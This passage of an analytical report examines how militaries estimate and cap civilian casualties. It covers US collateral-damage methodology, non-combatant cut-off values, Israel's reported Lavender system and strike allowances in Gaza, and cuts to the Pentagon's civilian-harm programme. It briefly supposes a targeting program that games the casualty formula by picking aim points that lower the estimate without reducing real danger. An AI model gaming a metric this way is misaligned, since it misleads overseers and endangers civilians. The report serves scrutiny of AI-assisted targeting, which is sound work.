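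In the house example, four involuntary shields at the target would raise the night-time total from 1.5 to 5.5, which rounds up to 6 and exceeds the limit. If the analyst decided that the four were volunteers, the total would return to 1.5, which rounds up to 2. The outcome would depend on a judgement about four people's motives, which may be impossible to make from aerial video.

In 2015 the Joint Chiefs of Staff made two changes to how analysts count human shields. They added "unwitting" shields, people whom the enemy has tricked into being at the target, which can raise the casualty estimate. They also told analysts to count only shields whom a change of weapon or method cannot protect, which can lower it. Suppose captors are holding ten people at one end of a base, and a small bomb aimed at the other end would not reach them. The 2009 edition told analysts to add all known involuntary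 shields within the large level 1 hazard area, while the 2015 edition lets them leave these ten out. That is reasonable for predicting what the bomb will do if it works, but the estimate the commander sees then omits ten people who could be hit if the bomb goes astray.

*Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), from the French military's doctrine centre, CICDE, also excludes voluntary shields who take a direct part in hostilities. But civilians who gather somewhere to discourage an attack, without blocking any forces, keep their protection and remain in the estimate. A French analyst could therefore count everyone in a crowd standing on a bridge to deter bombers, while a US analyst might class the same people as voluntary shields and count none of them.

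### What the estimate leaves out

The US method leaves out passers-by whose presence nobody can reasonably predict, such as drivers on a nearby road or people walking down the street. Analysts are supposed to include foreseeable crowds, such as spectators at a football match. The method also assumes that the weapon works. The radius allows for normal inaccuracy, but not for a failed guidance system or a pilot who changes the planned attack. The 2015 edition adds secondary explosions to the exclusions, so the estimate omits the harm from an ammunition store that the bomb sets off.

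Some weapons can be used without a formal estimate, including tank cannon, heavy machine guns and aircraft guns of up to 105 millimetres. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that requiring an estimate for these weapons would be impractical, and that their danger comes more from where the rounds land than from the explosive in each one. The law of proportionality still applies, but the commander has to apply it without the formal estimate.

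The estimate's largest omission is the risk that the target has been misidentified. Both editions note that most incidents of civilian harm result from attacks on the wrong target. If intelligence officers have listed a family's home as a command post, the estimate may count the neighbours but not the family. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs reworded the first question to make clear that identifying the target is not mainly the job of the analyst who estimates the casualties.

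Recent images solve only part of this problem. The 2015 edition requires images no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if a commander waives the limit and nothing appears to have changed. According to a footnote, this rule does not require anyone to update the intelligence database. At the school in Minab, a new photograph would have helped only if someone had compared it with the outdated record.

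These omissions can leave out more harm than the estimate includes. Suppose the estimate for an attack is zero civilian casualties, but there is a 5% chance that the target is really a home with 10 civilians inside and a 2% chance that the bomb hits a different building with 20 civilians inside. If everyone in the building it hits becomes a casualty, the average toll is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. A thousand such attacks would cause about 900 civilian casualties, although the estimates added up to zero.

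### The risk to the attacking forces

The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the method as a way to balance risks to the mission, friendly forces and civilians. Each level adds restrictions on the attack, which the Joint Chiefs acknowledge can raise the risk to friendly forces and the mission. For instance, a bomb that explodes underground may do less damage to its target, leaving troops to face surviving enemies. A required direction of approach may take an aircraft over air defences.

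The method produces a number for civilian casualties but not for the attacker's own. *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a Joint Staff briefing for the US military, includes a chart in which mission risk rises with each level, but the chart has no scale. A commander choosing between two plans would need another source for the expected losses of soldiers. The Joint Chiefs also allow the danger to friendly forces to outweigh the estimate, but they don't specify how much danger justifies how much civilian harm.

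The rule on attack direction became looser between the two editions. Most fragments fly forward along a bomb's path, so the direction of attack affects who gets hurt. At level 4, the 2009 edition required guided bombs to travel away from nearby civilian buildings, though commanders could drop the requirement if enemy defences made it impractical. By 2015 this was only an optional recommendation, which gave aircrews more freedom to avoid threats but removed a default precaution for civilians.

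Restrictions can also shift risk from one group of civilians to another. An artillery shell that bursts in the air is less likely to penetrate a house but spreads fragments more effectively over people outside. The Joint Chiefs strongly recommend air bursts for artillery at level 4 because they expect civilians to take shelter indoors. If people are queuing for water or fleeing, air bursts put them in greater danger.

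The estimates are likely to be least accurate when soldiers are in the greatest danger. The method does not limit self-defence, and the Joint Chiefs warn against using it as the only reason to delay an attack on a fleeting target. When time is short, an aircrew or a forward controller, who directs air strikes from near the target, can make a quick "field" estimate, often by voice. The 2015 edition describes this as a degraded form of the method that can increase risk.

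### Safe distances for civilians and soldiers

The US military also calculates how close its own troops can safely be to an explosion. US fire-support manuals traditionally label an attack "danger close" if friendly troops are close enough to have at least a 0.1% chance of being incapacitated. The civilian radius is based on a 10% chance of a serious wound. At first sight, US forces seem to accept 100 times as much risk to civilians as to their own soldiers.

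However, the two percentages measure different things. The calculation for soldiers assumes they are lying down in winter clothing and helmets, while the one for civilians assumes a person standing in summer clothing. Someone lying down is a much smaller target for flying fragments. The injuries counted also differ. A soldier counts as incapacitated if, within five minutes, the injury makes them unable to function in an assault, so a soldier can be seriously wounded without being counted.

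A simple model with invented figures shows how much this could matter. Suppose the risk from fragments falls with the square of the distance, and that at any given distance a standing civilian is ten times as likely to be seriously wounded as a prone soldier is to be incapacitated. If the civilian's risk is 10% at 100 metres, the soldier's is 1% there and falls to 0.1% at about 316 metres, where a standing civilian's risk would still be 1%. The distance at which soldiers face a 0.1% risk is then about three times the distance at which civilians face a 10% risk, although civilians face ten times the soldiers' risk at the same distance.

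The two thresholds have different consequences, so even a tenfold difference between them would not mean that a soldier's life counts for ten times as much as a civilian's. If a civilian building is inside the radius, the analyst looks for a safer weapon and may eventually have to estimate casualties. If soldiers are inside the danger-close distance, the person requesting the attack warns the crew or gunners, and the ground commander can accept the risk. The commander may want the attack because those soldiers would otherwise die. Soldiers who know a bomb is coming can also take cover, while civilians may have no warning.

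The same caution applies to the rules for training. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not allow the method to be used for live-fire exercises because it accepts more risk than training rules permit. An army can usually postpone an exercise without losing much, which is a good reason to accept less risk whoever lives nearby. So the stricter standard doesn't necessarily mean that the lives of people near US training ranges, who are mostly American soldiers and civilians, count for more.

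France explicitly separates the calculation of risk to civilians from that of risk to its own troops. According to CICDE, the French Defence Staff decides how much risk civilians may face, for example a 0.1%, 1% or 10% probability of death, and these levels have no fixed relationship to the safety distances for French troops. The percentages are not directly comparable with the American ones, which include serious wounds that are not fatal. If one serious wound in four were fatal, the US threshold of 10% would correspond to a 2.5% probability of death. CICDE also uses the term "collateral damage" for harm to friendly soldiers from a strike, but notes that the law of war does not deal with that harm.

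In Afghanistan, according to the Joint Staff, the rules for approving a strike depended on the nationality of the aircraft or other weapon system that carried it out. Aircraft from two allied countries flying over the same village could therefore have needed different approval for strikes with the same estimated harm.

### How accurate the estimates are

The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell analysts never to present a level 5 estimate as a precise "casualty count". They describe the method as conservative, meaning that it should overstate the harm when in doubt, and parts of it fit that description. Technical staff round the radius up and assume the least accurate guidance system for some weapons, and analysts round up the final total. A casualty factor of 1.0 counts everyone in the affected part of a building as a casualty, although some would probably escape unhurt.

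Other parts of the method lower the estimate. The factor of 0.25 for the outer half of the radius could be too low for a fragile building. Analysts count nobody in a building they judge to be shielded by another. The weapons data are mostly for rolling ground and soft soil, and the Joint Chiefs warn that the dangerous distance can be significantly greater on flat, open terrain. They also acknowledge that blast debris has injured civilians but that its effects have not been characterised. The method is therefore conservative about some effects of a weapon that works as planned, but not about the total harm from an air campaign.

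The Joint Staff briefing describes the procedures as rigorous and cites computer models based on physics, weapons tests and observations from combat. That evidence can show how far fragments travel, but it is much weaker for estimating how many people are in a house at night, and it can't show whether the house is a genuine target. The briefing gives no figures comparing earlier estimates with the number of civilians actually harmed.

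A proper test would group strikes by their estimates and compare those estimates with each group's actual toll. If the estimates are accurate, 100 strikes with an estimate of 2 each should cause about 200 civilian casualties in total. Investigators would have to count the wounded as well as the dead, and include strikes on wrong targets and strikes with an estimate of zero. Leaving these out could make the formula appear accurate even if the test missed most of the harm.

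Even a method that is accurate on average can underestimate casualties when planners use it to choose the option with the lowest estimate. Suppose a strike on either of two aim points would cause three casualties, but errors in the data produce estimates of two and four. The planner picks the first, and the strike causes one more casualty than predicted. The more options a planner compares, the more likely the lowest estimate is low because of an error.

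Software makes it easier to compare many options. By 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had authorised two programs for automated estimation, and the accompanying course included four hours on one of them. Neither edition of the instruction describes a system that learns from data, but Maven's weapon suggestions can still affect the estimate because the choice of weapon determines the radius.

A program that searches for any attack with an estimate of 5 or less could also exploit the casualty factor. It might test thousands of aim points and choose one that puts the neighbouring house just outside the inner half of the radius, cutting the estimate by three-quarters while hardly changing the residents' real danger. A formula in which the casualty factor fell gradually with distance would remove the advantage of choosing such a point. Image-recognition software could improve the population figures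 by counting people or detecting that a warehouse has become a shelter, but if it missed people under roofs or trees, the estimate would be too low wherever civilians had taken cover.

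## Limits on how many civilian deaths a commander may accept

An estimate of six civilian casualties may determine who has to approve a strike, but it doesn't in itself stop the strike. After 2001 the US military began setting a number, later called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV), for a campaign or a type of target. A commander could approve a strike if the estimate was at or below that number, but had to ask someone more senior if it was higher. According to the trade publication Defense Daily, that could be the head of the air operations centre, the regional commander, the defence secretary or even the president.

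The cut-off therefore determines which strikes a commander may approve without going to a higher authority. It isn't a legal limit, because a higher authority may lawfully approve a strike above it. For strikes below it, the commander still has to judge whether the harm would be excessive. With a cut-off of 5, a commander would have the authority to approve a strike expected to kill four civilians and destroy one parked truck, but the strike would probably be unlawful. A strike expected to kill eight might be lawful if it stopped a missile attack on a town, but a more senior officer would have to decide.

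An army can also restrict strikes by moving the decision up the chain of command, without changing how many civilian deaths it permits. Israel National News' *America presses Israel to tighten rules of engagement in Lebanon* (2026) reports that the Chief of Staff, and sometimes politicians, must now consent to air strikes that field officers used to approve.

### The American numbers

The practice dates from the first day of the war in Afghanistan, 7 October 2001. Peter Gersten, who ran the US Air Force's drone cell that day, told Defense Daily that an armed Predator had found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, getting into a car. A military lawyer in Florida stopped the strike because four people near Omar might have been civilians, though Gersten was sure they were bodyguards. Omar drove away, and US forces never caught him.

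Some months later, Centcom held a conference to agree on numbers in advance, so that a general could answer such an objection with "NCV value of 6. There's 4. I'm in." On Gersten's account, the number began as a way to get strikes approved. With a limit of six, the general would have had the authority to approve the strike even if all four bodyguards were civilians. Whether they were civilians would still have mattered for proportionality.

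For the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the limit was 30 civilian deaths. In the campaign against the Islamic State group (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria, the limit for most targets was zero for a long time, so a commander could approve a strike alone only if it was expected to harm no civilians. The limit depended on the target's importance. Gersten recalled that it was typically zero when the target was a low-level commander and 30 when it was Osama bin Laden. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) reported a looser policy in April of that year, while Defense Daily dates the change to the end of 2016.

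Gersten became a deputy commander in that campaign and sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of Centcom, to ask for authority to risk 15 civilian casualties. He says Austin told him to use his own judgement "100 times out of 100". If so, the cut-off delayed Gersten's requests but blocked none of them. It may still have prevented other strikes, because officers are unlikely to wake a general with a request they can't justify.

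### Why the Pentagon dropped the number

The Pentagon removed the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that the military had not found such values "to be either effective or useful". David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that a limit of zero goes far beyond the law and gives the enemy time to commit atrocities. Such a limit could lead to more civilian deaths than it prevents, depending on how many people the enemy would kill in that time. Suppose it prevents strikes that would have killed 60 civilians, but leaves ISIS in control of a town for two more weeks. The limit saves lives only if ISIS would kill fewer than 30 civilians a week. Deptula gave no figures for this comparison. He also treats a cut-off of zero as a ban on killing civilians, although officers could ask for permission to exceed it.

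Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting specialist who now advises the Dutch civilian-protection group PAX, had a different objection, which was that the military rarely compared its estimates with actual deaths, so nobody knew whether the estimates were accurate. For Iraq in 2003, his team had used old census figures. Garlasco preferred a wider set of measures, including training and investigations after a strike, over a limit based on an unreliable number.

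A bombing in Mosul in March 2017 supports Garlasco's argument. US forces dropped one bomb on a building to kill two snipers. The bomb set off explosives that ISIS had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike did not know they were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that he would have refused if he had known. A cut-off of zero could not have saved them, because it limits only the deaths that planners estimate beforehand. The same is true of the school in Minab if the planners believed they were striking a naval facility.

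Supporters of keeping a numerical limit were less concerned with its precision. Sarah Holewinski, by then at Human Rights Watch, called it a "forcing mechanism" that made commanders discuss acceptable harm before they entered a campaign. Airwars director Chris Woods said that civilian harm falls when senior leaders set a cut-off of 1 or 5 civilian deaths, and that pilots and planners far from the ground need such a check. Woods's claim is plausible, but comparing campaigns cannot prove it, because commanders tend to raise limits when they move into cities such as Mosul, where more civilians would die under any limit.

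A fixed cut-off may also suit a small air campaign better than a large war. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* argues that scale, speed and enemy interference would make it harder for US forces to minimise civilian harm in a major conflict, although the law would still apply. An army could set different cut-offs for different wars, as the United States did before 2018.

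Some critics called the cut-off itself a war crime. Graham (2018), in *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value*, rejected this because the statute of the International Criminal Court requires a mental element. That conclusion fits the cut-off's role as a rule of delegation, since the number does not show what a commander knew or intended in a particular attack.

### The rules in the Iran war

The US military keeps its current rules of engagement secret, but reporters have described how they changed before the war with Iran. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) cites more than a dozen current and former national security personnel who said that the Trump administration had lowered the level of authorization needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. Lowering the authorization level has much the same effect as raising a cut-off for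 civilian deaths, since junior commanders can approve more strikes on their own. Democracy Now!'s *No Stupid Rules of Engagement* (2026) takes its title from a promise by the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth.

The administration also ended the Pentagon's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme in 2025. The programme began in 2022 and called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, the kind of replacement for a numerical cut-off that Garlasco had wanted. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reports that Centcom's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one. The Pentagon also developed an AI assistant to speed up the work, according to Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. US forces therefore went to war in 2026 without the old cut-off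 in their doctrine or most of the staff whose work was meant to replace it. Senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the programme, and by August the Pentagon was considering restoring part of it, according to Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*.

### Lavender

Israel's limits in Gaza have drawn more attention than the American ones because officers reportedly applied them to targets that software had helped find. On 7 October 2023, fighters led by the Palestinian group Hamas attacked southern Israel, killing around 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages. Israel responded with one of the most intense bombing campaigns of recent decades. The main account of the software is *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call that relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence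 officers.

According to these officers, Lavender rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant, based on features they share with known militants. A 2021 book by an Israeli intelligence commander, which +972 Magazine cites, describes a similar system without naming Lavender and gives frequent changes of phone or address as examples of these features. Officers set the rating at which a person becomes a potential target. At one point, the list reached 37,000 people. Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a listed person entered the family home.

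About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked several hundred people on the list and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers act on the list without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each junior target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. That check could not catch cases in which a militant had given his phone to a son or brother, which the officer said were common.

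If one person in ten was wrongly listed, a list of 37,000 would wrongly include 3,700 people. The true figure may have been higher, because "affiliated with Hamas" is a looser standard than membership of its armed wing, and one source said the training data included civil defence workers. Officers also said they lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets. If 95% of the 10,000 people with the highest ratings were militants, and 85% of the next 10,000 were, the whole list would be 90% accurate, but the people added by lowering the threshold would be wrongly listed three times as often as the first 10,000.

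The IDF denies much of this. In April 2024, it said that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" (The Washington Times, 2024). In *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (2024), last updated in October 2026, the IDF describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence and says that a person's inclusion cannot be the only basis for an attack. It says that an analyst has to identify each target, another officer has to approve the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike.

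Footage of a 2023 lecture, obtained by +972 Magazine, supports part of the officers' anonymous account. In it, the head of an Israeli military data science centre described a system that found "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. The speaker said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold", and added that people make the final decisions. The lecture is hard to reconcile with the April denial, although the speaker did not name Lavender. It does not confirm the 37,000 names, the error rate or the 20-second checks.

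The IDF's account describes, in the present tense, what its procedures require. It doesn't show whether officers followed them in October 2023. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the systems, but that the evidence points to a greater concern for speed than for accuracy.

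### The allowances in Gaza

Two of +972 Magazine's sources said that in the first weeks of the war, officers were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on one junior fighter. Before the war, the army had allowed no civilian deaths in such attacks. The magazine's sources also said the army authorised killing more than 100 civilians in attacks on some senior commanders, and about 300 in a strike on the brigade commander Ayman Nofal.

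The officers disagreed about how long the lower allowance lasted. One said it was in force for most of his service. Another recalled that the limit was 15 in the first week, but officers hardly counted. This officer said the limit then fell to five before the army raised it again. A third said that mass bombing of junior fighters stopped after a week or two to save munitions. If so, much of that bombing took place before officers had approval to rely on Lavender without further checks.

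In December 2024 The New York Times published a separate investigation, based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. According to GDN Online's summary, immediately after the Hamas attack the Israeli military authorised mid-ranking officers to strike a wide range of targets where up to 20 civilians might die, so they could attack ordinary fighters at home among relatives and neighbours. In earlier wars, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary, many strikes were allowed only if officers expected no civilian harm, though officers could sometimes risk five civilian deaths and, rarely, ten. Israel Hayom's *NY Times report says IDF expanded civilian risk protocol after Oct 7* (2024) adds that the military cut back on warning shots and used statistical models of mobile phone use to estimate how many civilians were present.

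The figure of 20 therefore has much better support than the details about Lavender, although the two investigations may have shared some sources. The IDF told The New York Times that it had changed its rules of engagement, according to The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7, fueling high death toll*. The IDF's published reply of December 2024 neither confirms nor denies the figure. The IDF says its directives add restrictions to the law rather than replace it. It justifies the scale of its strikes by citing the invasion, the rocket fire, and Hamas's tunnels and presence among civilians. A senior officer told the Times that commanders had believed Israel's existence was at stake.

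This explanation is consistent with a higher cut-off, since a greater threat can increase the military advantage of a strike. But it doesn't address the officers' most serious allegation, that they applied one number to every junior fighter without weighing individual cases. The IDF denies this and says its procedures require a separate assessment for every strike and forbid attacks on a whole category of people. If officers treated 20 as automatic permission, they broke the rules the IDF describes and used a rule about delegated authority in place of the proportionality test.

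For similar targets, Israel's reported limits on civilian deaths in Gaza were higher than the US limits Gersten describes. He says the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero, while the reported limit in Gaza was 15 to 20 for someone even more junior. For the most important targets, he gives 30, compared with more than 100 in Gaza. Israel's limit for junior fighters was lower than the US limit of 30 in Iraq in 2003, but those two figures don't compare similar targets.

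### What an allowance of 20 implies

An officer who knowingly accepts *n* expected civilian deaths to kill a fighter treats that fighter's death as worth at least *n* civilian lives. This minimum depends on the strikes officers actually approved, rather than on the number of deaths they were permitted to risk. Officers permitted to risk 20 civilian deaths might have approved only strikes expected to kill one or two.

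*Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* cites 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. Airwars' *Patterns of harm analysis* found that in October 2023, when civilians died alongside relatives, an average of at least 15 family members were killed. Strikes with death tolls near the reported limit were therefore common, but these figures don't show whom the army was targeting or how many deaths it expected. If the army expected a strike to kill 3 people and it killed 18, that would be evidence of a bad estimate, not of a willingness to accept 18 deaths.

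The officer who recalled the changing limits provides better evidence. He said that when the limit fell from 15 to five, it became "really difficult for us to attack", because officers could no longer bomb a house when the whole family was at home. The lower limit could have had that effect only if many of the strikes officers wanted were expected to kill more than five civilians. The army then raised the limit. If his account is accurate, officers approved strikes in the upper part of the range, though he is one anonymous witness.

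Suppose an officer approved a strike on a junior fighter that was expected to kill 18 civilians, and believed that killing the fighter would save 0.2 Israeli lives on average. If saving Israeli lives was the only purpose, the officer valued an Israeli life at least 90 times as much as a Palestinian civilian's. If the officer also wanted to weaken Hamas's hold on Gaza, the implied ratio would be lower. Nobody has published the military's estimate of what killing one junior fighter achieved, so the real ratio is unknown.

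The choice of bomb gives a more direct comparison. Three officers said the army used only unguided bombs against junior fighters, to save guided ones for more important targets and a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. Suppose a guided bomb would have cost $28,000 more and killed seven fewer civilians. An officer who chose the unguided bomb would then be valuing each civilian life at no more than $4,000 plus a seventh of the guided bomb's value as a reserve for later fighting. A casualty limit doesn't prevent this choice if both bombs fall within it. An officer who considers only the limit and the price will choose the cheaper bomb, though the duty of precaution still requires choosing weapons that minimise civilian harm where feasible.

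Applying any such limit also depends on an estimate of how many civilians an attack will kill. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

### The same limit with more targets

A limit on civilian deaths per strike doesn't limit the number of strikes. The time it took to find targets used to partly restrain armies, and automated target lists remove much of that restraint. The table assumes a limit of 20 civilian deaths per strike, an average of four besides the person targeted, and a list on which one person in ten is not a fighter.

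| | 100 targets | 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Most civilian deaths the limit allows | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Expected deaths at four per strike | 400 | 4,000 |
| Civilians wrongly listed as fighters | 10 | 100 |
| Expected deaths of others in those mistaken strikes | 40 | 400 |

The estimate of civilian deaths leaves out people wrongly listed as fighters, so their deaths are additional to it. Each mistaken strike can still fall within the limit, even though the deaths of those nearby bring no military advantage.

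Lavender reportedly listed as many as 37,000 people at its peak. A limit of 20 civilian deaths for each person listed would in theory allow 740,000 deaths, almost a third of Gaza's population. The army could never have carried out that many strikes, and the IDF denies that the names were a target list. But with a list that long, the limit restrains total deaths far less than the supply of bombs and officers' willingness to strike do.

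Longer target lists also tend to include less important people. Suppose the first 100 targets are commanders, each important enough to justify 20 civilian deaths, and the next 900 are junior fighters who could each justify only five. Individual assessments would allow at most 2,000 deaths for the commanders and 4,500 for the junior fighters, or 6,500 in all. Replacing those assessments with a flat limit of 20 per target would allow 20,000.

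Review time also grows with the length of the list. One officer can review 1,000 names in less than six hours at 20 seconds each, but needs 250 hours at 15 minutes each. Because senior officers have little time, requiring a senior officer's approval, as Israel did in Lebanon in 2026, limits the number of strikes as well as the harm from each.

A cap on total harm would directly address the number of strikes. The New York Times described an order of 8 October 2023 that let strikes "cumulatively endanger up to 500 civilians each day", and Common Dreams reports that the order removed a previous limit. Even a cap of 500 would limit the army to 25 strikes a day if each endangered the full allowance of 20 civilians, so 1,000 such strikes would take 40 days.

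A daily cap also gives officers a reason to prefer strikes that endanger fewer civilians, because each civilian endangered leaves less room for other strikes. A limit of 20 per strike gives an officer no reason to prefer a strike that endangers five people to one that endangers 20. Under a daily cap of 500, the officer can make 100 strikes that endanger five people each, but only 25 that endanger 20 each. This effect disappears if the cap is too high to restrict strikes, and commanders might come to treat the cap as a quota.

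Both kinds of limit rely on estimates made before the strike. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, criticises the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Such a rule would apply after actual deaths, so it could help reveal a faulty database or a bad population estimate that earlier checks had missed. With Maven supporting almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, a pause after the first disaster could prevent the same error from recurring across thousands of targets. The rule would work only if the military investigated quickly enough to learn whom it had killed.

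## Which deaths are recorded and compensated afterwards

An army can correct a faulty estimate only if it finds out how many people its strikes have killed. Incomplete records can make estimates worse. Suppose planners predicted one civilian death in each of 1,000 strikes, and the strikes killed 3,000 civilians. If the army recorded only 900 of those deaths, the predictions would look slightly too high, and a planner who adjusted them to fit the record would lower them, although they were already too low.

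Software that learns from past strikes has the same problem, because its training data treats a strike with no recorded harm as harmless. Suppose strikes in towns and in remote villages each kill two civilians on average, but the army learns of 80% of the deaths in towns and only 20% of those in villages. A program trained on these records would predict 1.6 deaths per strike in towns and 0.4 in villages, so village strikes would appear four times safer even though they are equally deadly.

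Missing deaths also reduce the weight that civilians get in the scoring formula. If an army records all its own losses but only a share *r* of civilian deaths, estimates based on its records will show 6*r* civilian deaths for plan A and *r* for plan B. At equal weights, plan A then has the better score when

0.5 + 6*r* < 2 + *r*, that is, when *r* < 0.3.

An officer who sincerely valued soldiers and civilians equally would therefore choose plan A if the army recorded fewer than 30% of civilian deaths.

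### Starting from a list of names or from an allegation

An army can record its own deaths almost completely because it already has a list of its soldiers. When a soldier dies, the unit notices, the army tells the family, and survivors' benefits begin. Nobody has to prove that the soldier existed or which side they were on.

Records of civilian deaths usually start with an allegation. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* describes the US procedure. (The Trump administration has used that name for the Defense Department since September 2025.) Assessors first need a date, a time, a specific location and some indication that US forces may have caused harm. They then look for a matching US operation, and can recommend closing the case if they find none. If they find one, people not involved in the strike decide whether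 the strike "more likely than not" harmed civilians.

This standard is not especially strict. An allegation meets it if there is reason to believe that US forces harmed civilians and no stronger reason to believe that they didn't. But a yes-or-no test can distort the total. If each of ten strikes has a 40% chance of having killed five civilians, the expected toll is 20 deaths, but the official count is zero. At 60%, the expected toll is 30 and the official count is 50. The test can make the count too low or too high, but a lack of evidence mostly lowers it, because an allegation without a date or location may never be assessed.

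Units also have more incentive to report killing enemy soldiers than to report killing civilians. Ukrainian units submit video of the Russian soldiers they kill to earn points, whereas a unit that reports killing a civilian can expect an investigation.

### The programme to reduce civilian harm

In January 2022, after years of civilian deaths in Iraq, Afghanistan and elsewhere, the US defence secretary ordered a plan to prevent and respond to them. The Department of Defense published its *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* that August. The plan created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for training and analysis, teams to study civilian life around possible targets, and cells to assess harm after strikes. Its 133 actions, due by September 2025, included a shared database of civilian harm and training for "red teams", which challenge the identification of a target before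 an attack.

In December 2023 the Pentagon turned much of this into standing policy. In a new instruction, it told commands to assess civilian harm by a standard procedure, identify the causes and keep the results. The Joint Chiefs of Staff issued a more detailed instruction in July 2024 and interim guidance that September on combat assessment, the check on what a strike achieved. The assessment cells use information from these checks, so the guidance could affect whether a death is recorded.

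The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the programme had made real progress by February 2025 but had serious weaknesses. Hiring was slow, and the steering committee did not settle which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024. Testers found the database unusable. The July 2024 instruction lacked minimum standards for an assessment, such as a list of questions to answer and sources to consult, so two commands could still investigate similar strikes differently.

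### The cuts and the Pentagon's reasons

Early in 2025, the new defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave top commanders three options for the programme: cut its staff by 65%, keep only a small central office, or close it. According to Rose and Allam, nine commanders chose the first option, which preserved more of the programme than the others, and two rejected all three. Centcom warned in a memo that cuts would increase the "risk of target misidentification".

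Hegseth cut the staff by much more than 65%, from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time, by the start of the Iran war. Rose and Allam report that Centcom had said it needed at least nine of its 16 specialists but was left with one, though other accounts put the original team at ten. The Center of Excellence shrank from about 40 people to nine, and the Army stopped funding the database.

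Pentagon officials gave several reasons for the cuts. The Army's acting secretary called the programme redundant. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) attributes the cuts to a "realignment of priorities and resources". Officials told Rose and Allam that Hegseth considered the focus on civilians "woke" and out of step with "maximum lethality". Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, told the inspector general that the Center and the policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities. He also argued that the Pentagon was obeying the law because it had appointed a senior official for civilian casualties and the Center still had full-time staff.

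Redundancy seems a weak reason, because the Center existed partly so that commands would not each need their own experts, and one command told the inspector general that it had largely given up its own civilian-harm staff and functions by March 2025. Commanders argued that the programme made US forces more effective, because striking the wrong target wastes munitions and can prolong a war, but this claim is hard to test. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended setting goals and measures to show what the programme achieved. The Pentagon disagreed, so nobody can say how many deaths the programme prevented.

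### What the AI assistant does

The Center developed an AI assistant while it was losing most of its staff. It added its guidance on civilian harm to AskSage, a general AI platform the Army already used, and tested a version connected to Maven. According to the Department of War, the assistant cut by 97% the time that one headquarters needed to validate information about the civilian environment in an exercise.

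In the exercise, staff used the assistant to check information about civilians in an area. This can help them avoid harm before a strike, but it doesn't establish whom a strike has killed. Turse describes the tool as a way to speed up assessments, which could wrongly suggest that it investigates deaths. The published 97% figure measures only speed, so it would be the same if the assistant missed a school that a slower reviewer would have found.

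AI could help after a strike by matching videos and local reports to the military's record of where its bombs fell. But a program trained on past US assessments would repeat their omissions, and might learn to dismiss the kinds of reports that earlier assessors dismissed for lack of time.

### Congress and the question of restoration

One federal law requires the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties and an official to oversee compliance with it, and a second requires the Pentagon to operate the Center. In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the second law. A year later, the inspector general concluded that the Pentagon lacked the staff and tools to comply fully with its own policy, and so "may not comply" with it. Representative Adam Smith told the Army's leader at a hearing, "You are in violation of the law right now", according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with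 Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*.

In a July letter to Hegseth, Crow and Warren (2026) and other Democratic lawmakers asked what had happened to $11.6 million that Congress had meant for civilian-harm work in 2026. They also asked whether Centcom had finished a civilian-harm policy before it began bombing Iran. In August, Reed (2026) demanded in *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report* that Hegseth testify and set a date for publishing the inquiry into the Minab school strike.

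Colby had proposed a partial revival in April. Rose and Allam report that it would employ 70 people full-time, about 35% of the original staff, to handle investigations, reports to Congress and payments to victims. Nine commanders had chosen the same staff size a year earlier. The Center would move from the Army to the Joint Staff, and every regional command could rebuild a team. *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (WJCT, 2026) reports that the Pentagon was still only exploring the idea at the end of August. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that in September the Pentagon sent no delegation when a civilian-protection group that the United States had co-founded met at NATO headquarters. By early December there was no public confirmation that the programme had restarted. Colby's review of the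 underlying policy was due by the end of the month.

### The official count for 2025

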